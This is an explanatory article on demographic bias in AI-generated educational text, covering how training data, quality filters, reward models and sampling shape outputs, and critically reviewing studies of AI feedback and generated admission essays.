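# Demographic bias in AI-generated text for education and testing

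## Where language models write for students, and what counts as bias

Demographic bias in AI-generated educational text is a pattern in which programs such as ChatGPT write more like some social groups than others, or write differently depending on how someone describes the student. The text may be anything that students learn from, hand in or see in an exam. The groups are mostly defined by race, sex, first language, disability and family income. The programs are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word piece.

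Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) as a middle-school English teacher would. They then ran the same essays again with one sentence added about the writer, such as "The student is White," and the comments changed. One comment to a writer described as Black began "Your personal story is powerful!" One comment to a writer described as White advised against the first person and asked for factual evidence instead of opinion. Those two comments came from different models, so they are only an illustration. The evidence is the word counts across all the feedback, which shifted with the description. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) are well behind those in use in late 2026.

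### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far (the teacher's instruction, the essay, the sentence about the student) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, correctly describes the aim as predicting the most probable next token, but in use a chatbot usually picks the token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often.

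Suppose a comment has got as far as "Your opening is", and the model gives "strong" a probability of 50%, "clear" 30% and "vague" 20% (the numbers are invented). Run the same prompt many times and about one comment in five will call the opening vague. A setting called temperature controls how much the lottery matters. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, then the probability of token i is

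exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At T = 1 the three words keep their 50, 30 and 20%. At T = 0.5 they get about 66, 24 and 11%, and close to zero the model writes "strong" practically every time. Tan and colleagues used the default of 1.0. Each choice also feeds into the next one, so a comment that has started with "vague" will probably go on to find fault.

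Because of this randomness, one prompt gives different outputs on different days, and attributing a difference between comments to the student's description requires many outputs for each description. Randomness is a problem for standardized tests even without bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a guide for US state education agencies, says that a scoring system must be deterministic, meaning that the same answer always gets the same mark.

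Adding the sentence "The student is Hispanic" to a prompt can change the feedback because its tokens slightly shift the probabilities of all the later ones. This can happen even if nobody wrote a rule about how to treat Hispanic students.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the token the human author actually wrote slightly more likely. This repeats many times, on text that Delikoura and colleagues list as textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. Words that human writers tend to put together therefore become likely to appear together in the model's output. Tan gave a similar explanation to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, saying that the models "are picking up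 on the biases that humans exhibit." This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared outputs and did not trace any of them back to training text.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, in which it learns from example answers and from ratings of answers. Typically, a rater compares two replies to the same request, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its politeness, encouragement and tidy paragraphs, comes from post-training. A model can come to favour some group at either stage, depending on whose writing was used in pretraining or whose taste guided the ratings.

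Schools and test makers then adapt the models for their own uses. Lorié and Dadey describe fine-tuning, which is further training that specializes a model for a task such as writing test questions or classifying student responses. Products for teachers usually add standing instructions before whatever the teacher types, and these can include facts about the student.

### Who uses models for what

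*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 used AI in preparing assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Use is lower among American teenagers. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a national survey from spring 2026, found that 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for schoolwork. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that use among middle school, high school and college students rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

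Estimates of AI use among teachers are less consistent. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year. The research center of the trade paper Education Week found 61% in 2025, after 34% in 2023 and 32% in 2024 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). The 24-point gap is too wide to be sampling noise and most likely comes from how each survey worded its question and whom it reached. The lower figure has more support. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports 59% from a separate Gallup poll, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Education Week's figure has since leveled off.

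Teachers who use AI may also use it only occasionally. In England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which drew on an app that polls thousands of teachers a day, found in late 2025 that only 12% had never used AI for school work, but 14% had used it in planning their most recent lesson. In the United States, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 37% of teachers used AI to prepare lessons at least once a month. Most teachers there work out for themselves what to type. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found in early 2026 that 18% of US public school teachers had any formal guidance from administrators.

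Test makers publish less about their use of AI, but ETS, the American organization behind the TOEFL and the GRE, says that close to 80% of its assessment content, including questions and reading passages, starts as AI-generated drafts. Its staff review each draft before it can appear in a test. The figure is self-reported and may not hold for the rest of the industry. ETS also reports that many credentialing bodies, which had tried AI mainly on practice questions, became more interested during 2025 in piloting it on live exam content.

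By kind of text, the most useful recent figures are these:

| Kind of text | How common |
|---|---|
| Essays and homework answers | 12% of UK undergraduates have put AI text directly into assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong); 25% of US teens who use AI for schoolwork take an answer and use it as it is (Common Sense Media) |
| Feedback | 40% of those US teens get comments on an answer they wrote first (Common Sense Media) |
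| Explanations | 61% of UK undergraduates have had AI explain concepts while preparing assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong) |
| Stories, worksheets and practice problems | 50% of teachers in England who use AI make quizzes with it (Wespieser); 33% of US teachers made worksheets with it at least monthly in 2024–25 (Gallup) |
| Test questions | 45% of teachers in England who use AI make test materials with it (Wespieser) |
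| Marks and reports | 39% of teachers in England who use AI write school reports with it (Wespieser); AI alone scores some ETS tests, and shares the scoring of others with people (ETS) |

Teachers seem more reluctant to use AI for judging student work than for preparing lessons. *Teaching With AI* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) found that 94% of educators in one US district used AI in some way, but that grading and feedback were among the less common uses. Heavy users may differ. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* studied heavy users of one popular classroom product and found that the middle and high school teachers among them used it mainly for instructional materials, feedback and assessment. Students also get a good deal of AI feedback without a teacher's involvement, by asking a chatbot directly.

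### Three things that go by the name of bias

People use the one word for at least three different findings, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Default text is what a model writes when the prompt does not describe the writer or reader. Some groups already write more like it than others do. Suppose a model's sample lab report reads most like the work of students from professional families. That resemblance alone does not make the sample unfair. Lab reports have conventions, and if the school teaches them to everybody, a sample that follows them may most help students who did not learn them at home. Fairness also depends on who is disadvantaged by writing differently from the sample. If the task is to interpret data but the marker rewards polished phrasing, students who already write like the sample gain marks for something the task did not ask for. Learning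 is also affected unequally if students whose writing differs from the sample give up a perfectly good way of explaining things in order to sound like it.

**Some text changes when someone describes the student differently.** Identity prompting means telling a model the student's race, sex, family background or similar traits. A paired-prompt test, such as the opening experiment, measures the effect by giving a model the same task twice, changing only the name or label, and comparing the outputs.

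Here too, a difference can be harmless or even what the student wanted. A girl with dyslexia might tell a chatbot about it to get shorter sentences. Common Sense Media found that 44% of US teens with a formal special-education or disability plan had set up or adjusted AI tools to fit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Tan and colleagues also allow that some personalization may be desirable. Personalization becomes unfair if the girl gets simpler wording but also fewer comments on an argument that needed them. The Hechinger Report argues that if some groups of students are regularly spared criticism while others have to sharpen their reasoning, they do not get equal chances to improve. Testing whether that happens would require looking at students' later drafts and later learning. Tan and colleagues' experiment cannot settle it because they analyzed the comments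 themselves and had no students revise in response.

Some labels are also more useful to a teacher than others. Knowing that a student has a learning disability may help in phrasing a comment, but the fact that a student is Black does not help determine whether the second paragraph lacks evidence, which the model can check by reading it. Changing feedback based on race therefore needs much more justification than changing it based on a learning need, although educators who favor acknowledging students' cultures in class would say that some justification exists.

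**A question or mark is faulty if it depends on something other than the construct.** The construct is the knowledge or skill a test is meant to measure, such as how well a student understands and applies a state's English standards. Education Week (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which AI tools graded an essay lower if it mentioned listening to rap to improve focus than if it mentioned classical music, with the rest of the text unchanged. Taste in music is not part of writing skill, so the difference in grades is a fault no matter who wrote the essay. It becomes a demographic bias if students from some groups write about rap more often.

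A gap in average scores is only weak evidence of this kind of bias. One group of pupils might do worse on a fractions test because their school went half a year without a math teacher. In that case, the test measures a real difference in knowledge of fractions, and the injustice happened earlier, at the school. A gap between pupils who are equally good at fractions would count against the test, and might appear if a question about ski passes confuses children who have never seen one. Test makers call this differential item functioning (DIF) and check each question for it.

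Fixing one of the three may not fix the others. If a school removes every description of the student from its prompts, the model can no longer react to a label, but its default style doesn't change and the question about ski passes stays in the test. The model may still react to identity to some extent, since it can sometimes infer who a student is from the writing itself.

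## How uneven training data becomes uneven text

Skewed training data affects what a student reads only by changing the probabilities a model uses to choose words. Those choices depend on who wrote the text that developers collected, which parts of it they discarded, which replies raters rewarded in post-training, and how the program samples words when it generates text. A bias toward one group can grow at any of these steps and shrink at some of them.

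### Who writes the text

Many training sets draw on the same few sources: Wikipedia, books, news sites and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) summarizes what was known about the people behind these sources. Women have long been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors, and few editors live in rural areas. In an open copy of the web collection used to train OpenAI's early model GPT-2, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets. Racial minorities made up 17% of US newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37% of the population. Pages entered the collection because Reddit users had upvoted links to them, and 71% of Reddit users were male in 2016.

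Web pages rarely state their author's race or income, so much of the newer research looks at dialect instead. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training sets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak (one of their examples is "He be driving"). Their classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged 0.18% of documents in the set with the most and 0.007% in one of those with the least. In FineWeb-Edu, which its makers filtered strictly for educational content, it flagged about 0.0009%.

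These counts are rough, and the real ones may be lower. Three annotators who speak African American Language read a sample of flagged documents from C4, a widely used training set. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those the classifier was surest about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators thought that about half of the documents that did contain the dialect, including some corporate marketing posts, were unlikely to be by a native speaker. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 therefore learns the dialect partly from song lyrics and advertising. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no better than chance on which ones.

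A model trained on little text in a dialect should predict that dialect poorly, and the evidence seems to support this. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on the same reasoning problems in African American Language and in mainstream American English. Their average prediction error was 0.56 nats per token higher on the African American Language version. Nats are natural-log units, so a typical token in that version got about 57% of the probability of a typical token in the mainstream version (e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57). Models generate text that they assign high probability, which helps explain why they write in mainstream English by default. The size of the gap is less certain, because the problems came from popular public benchmarks and the models may have seen some of the mainstream originals in training.

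### What quality filters throw away

Much of the raw web is boilerplate, computer code, pornography or spam, so developers have to filter it. To help decide which web pages to keep for GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier that scored each page by how much it resembled text the company considered good. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter to find out whose writing it favours, working from OpenAI's published description because the original was not public.

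Their replica is a logistic regression, which gives every word or short word sequence a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability that the text is high quality. They trained it on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large book collection and the news-heavy web collection described above, as examples of high quality, and on 240 million words taken at random from Common Crawl for contrast. It correctly classified text not used in training 92% of the time.

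They then needed text whose origins they could trace, and chose US high school newspapers because the genre is the same everywhere and researchers can match each school's address to census data. They collected articles from school sites that used the same website template and kept 910,000, published from 2010 to 2019 by 1,410 high schools across all 50 states and Washington, D.C. For the 968 schools with enough data, they averaged the scores of each school's articles and ran a regression to estimate how the average varied with each trait of the school or its area, holding the other traits fixed.

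| Difference between two schools | Difference in average quality score |
|---|---|
| County's population 14 percentage points less rural | +1 percentage point |
| 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree | +1 percentage point |
| Local home values twice as high | +1 percentage point |
| Four times as many students | +1 percentage point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 percentage points |

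Student-teacher ratio and charter or magnet status made no clear difference. Each effect in the table is small, but the factors behind them tend to occur together. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where the median home value is $400,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where the median home value is $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. The regression predicts an average about 12 percentage points higher for the urban school.

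Together, these traits explained only 14% of the variance between schools, so the score is a poor guide to the wealth of any one school. Subject matter seems to affect the score more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what their students write about rather than how they write.

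The filter's scores hardly tracked good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, the English test for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of just 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction.

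The experiment could not include schools without a website or wealthy schools with their own publishing platforms. ZIP codes are also a crude stand-in for students' families. Most importantly, the team did not train a language model on the text that passed the filter, so the experiment shows whose writing the filter ranked lower but not how filtering changed a model's output.

Later filters vary in design, but most still favour mainstream English. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on web pages in mainstream English and African American Language, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as one of their examples of good text, so a formal reference text does not always produce the same bias. *AboutMe* (2024), which compared filter scores for websites whose authors describe themselves in different ways, also found that the results depend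 on how developers build the filter and which reference text they choose.

Simpler filters can remove text just as unevenly. C4's filter removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. By the counts in *Data Caricatures*, it cut the whole collection by about 8% and the documents flagged as African American Language by about 37%. The filter also lowered the share of dialect texts that annotators considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to imitate, so dropping it would have drawbacks too.

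### What post-training rewards

Human raters cannot read the millions of replies that a model produces during post-training. Developers often train a second program, called a reward model, on a sample of human ratings, and it then scores replies in the raters' place. Training pushes the language model toward high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If p is a reply's probability before training, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

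new probability ∝ p · exp(r / β),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. (In Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the same formula appears with β as the inverse of the one here.) Real training only approximates this.

Suppose a pretrained model opens a comment with one phrasing 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and raters slightly prefer the first. If the first phrasing's reward is higher by exactly β, its odds grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), from 1.5 to about 4.1, and the split becomes roughly 80/20. A modest preference among raters can therefore turn a mild imbalance into a strong one. If the rarer phrasing has the higher reward by the same amount, it becomes the more common one, at about 64%.

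Reward models may favour one group's language, but this is less settled than the arithmetic. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, before and after translating the prompts and replies into African American Language. Speakers of the dialect had checked the translation rules. All 17 models picked the better reply less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Even when the prompt was in the dialect, all 17 scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in the dialect, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.34 and 0.85.

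The pattern did not hold for text written by people. Across 2,365 human-written pairs, some models favoured the dialect, slightly fewer favoured mainstream English, and many favoured neither strongly. Some of the penalty in the main test may therefore have been for awkward translation. The human-written pairs are an imperfect check, though, since most were tweets and none came with a prompt.

Elle's tests of ten reward models also found unstable preferences. The tests kept the reply the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the effects were small (d of 0.25 or less) and changed direction with the task. On average, the mainstream version scored higher for algorithm problems and the dialect version for logic and planning. The two studies varied different things, so both can be right. Reward models may push replies toward mainstream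 English without consistently penalizing people who ask in another dialect.

A push toward mainstream replies is not obviously bad. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that wrote in their dialect as less trustworthy than one that wrote in mainstream English. But the push would be a nuisance to a student who wanted help writing dialogue in that dialect for a story set in her neighbourhood.

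The effect of post-training on style is much clearer. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of more than 8,000 texts, including news, fiction, academic prose and podcasts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with what the human authors wrote next, using 66 features of grammar and word choice. Llama 3 models that had only been pretrained stayed fairly close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned versions (those that had been through post-training) and GPT-4o did not. They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and participle clauses, as in "The students, working in pairs, measured the ramp", at 2 to 5 times. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

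*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) is consistent with this, as the model closest to human writing was a pretrained Llama 3.1. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) also fits. It measured how much a reply shares sentence structures with the previous turn, and found pretrained models at or near the human level and every instruction-tuned model above it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) seems to conflict with these findings. Its 13 models, including pretrained ones, departed from human rates on 15 to 23 of 24 features, and post-training brought no improvement. But the threshold for a departure was 10%, so the count doesn't distinguish slight departures from large ones.

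A dense, noun-heavy style is a demographic bias only if some groups already write that way more than others. AI-generated application essays do resemble those written by more privileged applicants.

Post-training changes stereotypes much less than it changes style. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one calling people in Italy lazy and one calling them diligent, and measured the share of pairs in which a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, that share rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level to the end of post-training. In three model families studied more closely, post-training strengthened stereotypes about professions by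 14% in one and 10% in another, and weakened them by 9% in the third. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

### How the choice of words sharpens a lean

Dividing a token's raw score by the temperature T, as the program does before each pick, is the same as raising its probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling. Return to the two phrasings at 60% and 40%:

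| Setting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 and 0.40, unchanged | 60/40 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.60² = 0.36 and 0.40² = 0.16, rescaled | about 69/31 |
| Always take the likeliest | no lottery | 100/0 |

The effects of post-training and sampling also compound. If post-training has already made the split 80/20, sampling at T = 0.5 makes it about 94/6. A higher temperature could in principle reverse the shift from post-training, but getting from 80/20 back to 60/40 would take a temperature of about 3.5, which would also flatten every other choice in the text and produce gibberish. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which had models answer survey questions as members of various groups, found a milder form of this problem. Higher temperatures gave more varied answers but also many more invalid ones, and one model's answers stayed too uniform even at high settings.

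Measured effects are less regular than those in the table, because a real text involves hundreds of token choices and each one affects the next. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. At T = 1, 78.6% of the protagonists were women. When the program always took the most likely token, the share rose only to 81.7%. The changes within individual occupations were probably larger than this average. A program that always takes the most likely token writes the same story every time it gets the same prompt, so the protagonist for that prompt is always a woman or always a man. In the average, occupations that become all male offset those that become all female.

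*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four models that wrote computer code, and no single temperature gave the least bias in all of them. Bias fell steadily as the temperature came down in one model, codechat-bison, but showed no steady trend in the others. Lowering the temperature favours the likelier token at each pick, but it does not reliably make a whole text more biased.

Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. Che and colleagues found that the default program for one of them, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probability. A less likely word must therefore be drawn and then also selected. They estimate that an option with a 40% probability ends up appearing 22% of the time, even at T = 1. LLaDA itself gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman,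 but its default program made the manager a woman in 21% of stories.

### Which steps have causal evidence

Sampling is the easiest step to test, because a researcher can change the sampling setting without changing the model and compare the outputs. There is also good evidence that post-training shifts style. A pretrained Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version share the same pretraining, so pretraining data alone cannot explain the difference between them. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, because the companies do not publish the details.

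Showing that the training text causes a bias is harder, because someone has to change the text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training data and versions of the model saved during training. They started from an early point in pretraining and edited the next batch of documents. Where a document mentioned a job that the model associated with men, they changed the male pronouns to female ones, and they did the reverse for jobs it associated with women. They then resumed training on the edited batch. For comparison, they also retrained on the unaltered batch, because even identical runs came out slightly different.

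Each test sentence mentioned two people by their jobs and used one pronoun, and the model had to say which person the pronoun meant. Before the change, the model did better when the right answer fitted the stereotype. That advantage shrank afterward in both model sizes, for jobs stereotyped as male and as female. An earlier experiment on another model family, Pythia, had the same result. This is solid evidence that the pairing of words in training text causes some gender bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues' results indicate that it is not the only cause.

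The causal evidence on filtering training data is weak. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 in another. Chance could account for much of these changes, since ten copies of a smaller model, trained on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting point and the order of training), differed by up to 3.9 points on the same test. Removing Reddit from the data brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions.

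A reward model can also pass on leanings from its pretraining, along with its raters' tastes. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two pretrained families on identical ratings. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward models built on Llama leaned toward words like "freedom" and those built on Gemma toward words like "love". The difference persisted through considerable further training.

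No comparable experiment exists for dialect. Elle trained no models and says the study cannot show where in training the gap arises. Gururangan and colleagues' newspaper study examines only the filter. None of these teams retrained a model with more writing by rural or low-income students to see whether its essays or feedback changed, so the filter's effect on the text students see remains a reasonable inference.

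*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that retraining a model for every candidate mix of data is often infeasible. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as a cheap way to experiment. Men appear more often than women in its training texts, and the models show the same skew. These results may not carry over to the chatbots that students use. Qwen2.5-7B, which is far larger and has been through post-training, made nearly four in five of its protagonists women.

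## Whose writing generated essays resemble

Most of the evidence that generated application essays resemble those of privileged students comes from one group of researchers and their collaborators, who had many real essays from before ChatGPT and information about the people who wrote them. *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony* (Alvero et al., 2024) compared over 150,000 essays by applicants to American universities with over 25,000 texts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. It concluded that the generated essays were most like those of men from privileged backgrounds. The finding about privilege is better supported than the finding about men, and "most like" is a fairly weak claim.

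### The essays and the word counts

The human essays came from two very different groups. One was all 35,789 Californians who identified as Latinx and applied to the University of California in 2016–17. The team joined each applicant's four short essays into one document. The other was 10,619 people who had applied to the engineering school of a private university in the Northeast by November 1, 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. Each wrote three essays, but the team analyzed only the one for the Common App, a national application platform. About 44% of the University of California applicants had a parent with a college degree, compared with about 80% of the private university applicants.

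The team gave the models the university's name and the same essay questions that applicants had chosen, in the same proportions. The prompts contained nothing about the applicant, so the essays are what the models write by default. The temperature was 1.2, which is fairly high. At 0.6 and below, several essays opened with the same sentence about looking back on high school, and above 1.2, irrelevant text and stray character codes began to appear.

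The team then reduced every document to 76 numbers using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word in a dictionary of categories. Most of these numbers, called style features, are percentages, such as the share of words that are verbs or that refer to family. LIWC ignores word order, so a shuffled essay would get nearly the same scores as the original. The appendix by Alvero, Lee and colleagues lists the averages, and some of the gaps between people and models are enormous:

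| Average share of words | Public applicants | GPT-3.5, same questions | Private applicants | GPT-3.5, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than six letters | 19.8% | 39.3% | 20.9% | 33.2% |
| Verbs | 16.3% | 8.2% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| About achievement | 3.8% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| About family | 0.68% | 0.12% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| "She", "he" and related forms | 0.52% | 0.01% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

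### One feature at a time

To compare people and models on a single feature, Alvero et al. used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Take verbs as an example. For any percentage x, let F(x) be the share of human essays with at most x% verbs and G(x) the same share for generated essays. The distance is the widest gap between the two at any x:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

The measure is 0 if the two sets have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. For long words, it is close to 1 between GPT-3.5 and the public applicants. If both sets follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the appendix, about 99.9% of the applicants' essays fall below a cutoff of 31% and about 99.9% of the generated essays fall above it.

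For the social comparison, the team selected the features that differed between groups of applicants at both universities. This gave 29 features for sex, 37 for parents' education and 25 for the economic connectedness of the applicant's ZIP code. Economic connectedness is a measure from Opportunity Insights, a research group that studies social mobility. It is calculated for residents with below-median SES, as twice the share of their friends who have above-median SES. A score of 1 means that half of these residents' friends are above the median, as would be expected if class had no effect on friendship.

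For each feature, the team checked which group's distribution was closer to that of the generated essays. The results varied slightly by model and university. Men's essays were closer than women's on 66 to 79% of the features, and essays by applicants with a college-educated parent were closer than the rest on 76 to 81%. Essays by applicants from better-connected ZIP codes were closer on 80 to 92%.

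These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear because the features overlap. LIWC counts "I" in its own category, as a personal pronoun, and as a pronoun. Ten of the 25 features for connectedness count some type of pronoun or verb, and all ten point to the better-connected ZIP codes. There are probably far fewer than 25 independent comparisons.

Many of the features on which the generated essays were closer to men's concern family, home, the body or feelings. The generated essays hardly mention these topics and contain almost no people. Men apparently wrote about these topics less than women did, which would make their essays closer to the generated ones. On words for males, such as "father" and "he", the generated essays were closer to women's in all four comparisons, presumably because women used those words less than men did.

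### The nearest human twin

Alvero et al. also compared all 76 features at once. For each generated essay they looked for its "twin", the human essay with the highest cosine similarity. If f and g are the lists of numbers for the two essays, then

similarity = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖),

where f · g means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖f‖ is the length of f as an arrow in space (the square root of the sum of its squares). A score of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions.

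When only long words and verbs are compared, GPT-3.5 averages 39.3% long words and 8.2% verbs, and the average public applicant uses 19.8% and 16.3%, which gives a similarity of 0.89. A hypothetical applicant with 26% long words and 12% verbs would score 0.97, despite being 13 percentage points below the model on long words. A twin is therefore the closest available applicant, but may not be very close to the model.

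The people behind the twins looked like this:

| Essays | Women | College-educated parent | Average connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public applicants | 61.6% | 43.7% | 0.84 |
| Twins of GPT-3.5 essays | 71.7% | 46.5% | 0.87 |
| Twins of GPT-4 essays | 44.7% | 43.9% | 0.89 |
| All private applicants | 33.8% | 80.0% | 1.06 |
| Twins of GPT-3.5 essays | 31.6% | 95.7% | 1.13 |
| Twins of GPT-4 essays | 30.3% | 93.1% | 1.14 |

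In the paper's best-known result, about 95% of the twins among private applicants had a college-educated parent, compared with 82% of all private applicants according to the text, or 80% according to the table. Among public applicants, the difference was under 3 points with GPT-3.5 and almost zero with GPT-4.

The paper's text and table disagree about sex. According to the text, the twins were more often women than applicants in general were, at both universities. In the table, this is true only of GPT-3.5 with the public applicants, and in the other three comparisons the twins were more often men. The apparent conflict between single features, which point to men, and whole essays, which point to women, therefore arises mostly in one comparison.

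The two methods can still disagree because they weight features differently. The feature-by-feature test counts every selected feature once, so family words matter as much as verbs. Cosine similarity apparently used the raw percentages, so features with high percentages dominate. Adding family words to the two-feature example changes the similarity by less than 0.001. The models resembled men on some features by leaving people out, but this resemblance therefore has almost no effect on the twin comparison. The feature-by-feature test also used only features that separated men from women at both universities. Over a wider set of features, women in the public group were slightly closer to the models.

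Generated essays vary so little that the same applicant's essay could be the closest match for many of them. If a few hundred applicants were the matches for 10,000 generated essays, the percentages would depend heavily on who those applicants happened to be. Among the public applicants, the share of matches who were women did fall from 72% to 45% when the model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The evidence doesn't support saying that these models write like either sex.

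### Predicting a neighbourhood from style

Finally, the team fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the style features, to predict the connectedness of an applicant's ZIP code. They then applied the same formula to the generated essays, as if applicants had written them.

The formula, which uses counts of word types, accounted for 57% of the variation in connectedness among public applicants (R² = 0.57) but only 15% among private applicants (R² = 0.15). The amount of text may best explain this gap, since Alvero et al. analyzed four essays by each public applicant and one by each private applicant. They suggest instead that the private applicants' ZIP codes varied less, but their table gives both groups the same standard deviation, 0.25. They sensibly based their conclusions on the formula for public applicants.

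That formula gave the GPT-3.5 essays an average predicted connectedness of 1.33, compared with a real average of 0.84 for the public applicants. This is the difference between a place where 42% of poorer residents' friends are better off and one where about two-thirds are. It is also roughly the gap between a ZIP code near the middle of the sample and one in the top tenth. The GPT-4 essays had an even higher predicted average.

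The formula was fitted to human essays, and its predictions for generated essays may be unreliable because those essays fall far outside the human range. Similarly, a line fitted to the heights of children between 5 and 12 would predict that a 40-year-old is more than three metres tall. The average GPT-3.5 essay is 5.6 standard deviations above the average public applicant's on long words and 3.2 below on verbs. If each extra percentage point of long words added 0.02 to predicted connectedness (an invented weight), the difference between a human essay with 18% long words and one with 22% would be 0.08. The difference between the average applicant and GPT-3.5 would be 0.39, which is most of the reported gap, but no applicant's essay is extreme enough to show whether the relationship is still linear at that point. A high R² doesn't show this either, because it only measures how well the formula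 works on human essays.

A sum of 76 weighted features can produce a reasonable number for bad reasons, so the fact that 1.33 is an ordinary value for a ZIP code doesn't make the estimate more reliable. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because the separate features and the twins, who are real people with real addresses, also lean toward better-connected places. But the table shows the twins leaning that way by only 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.49 for the regression.

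### A sample of one ethnic group

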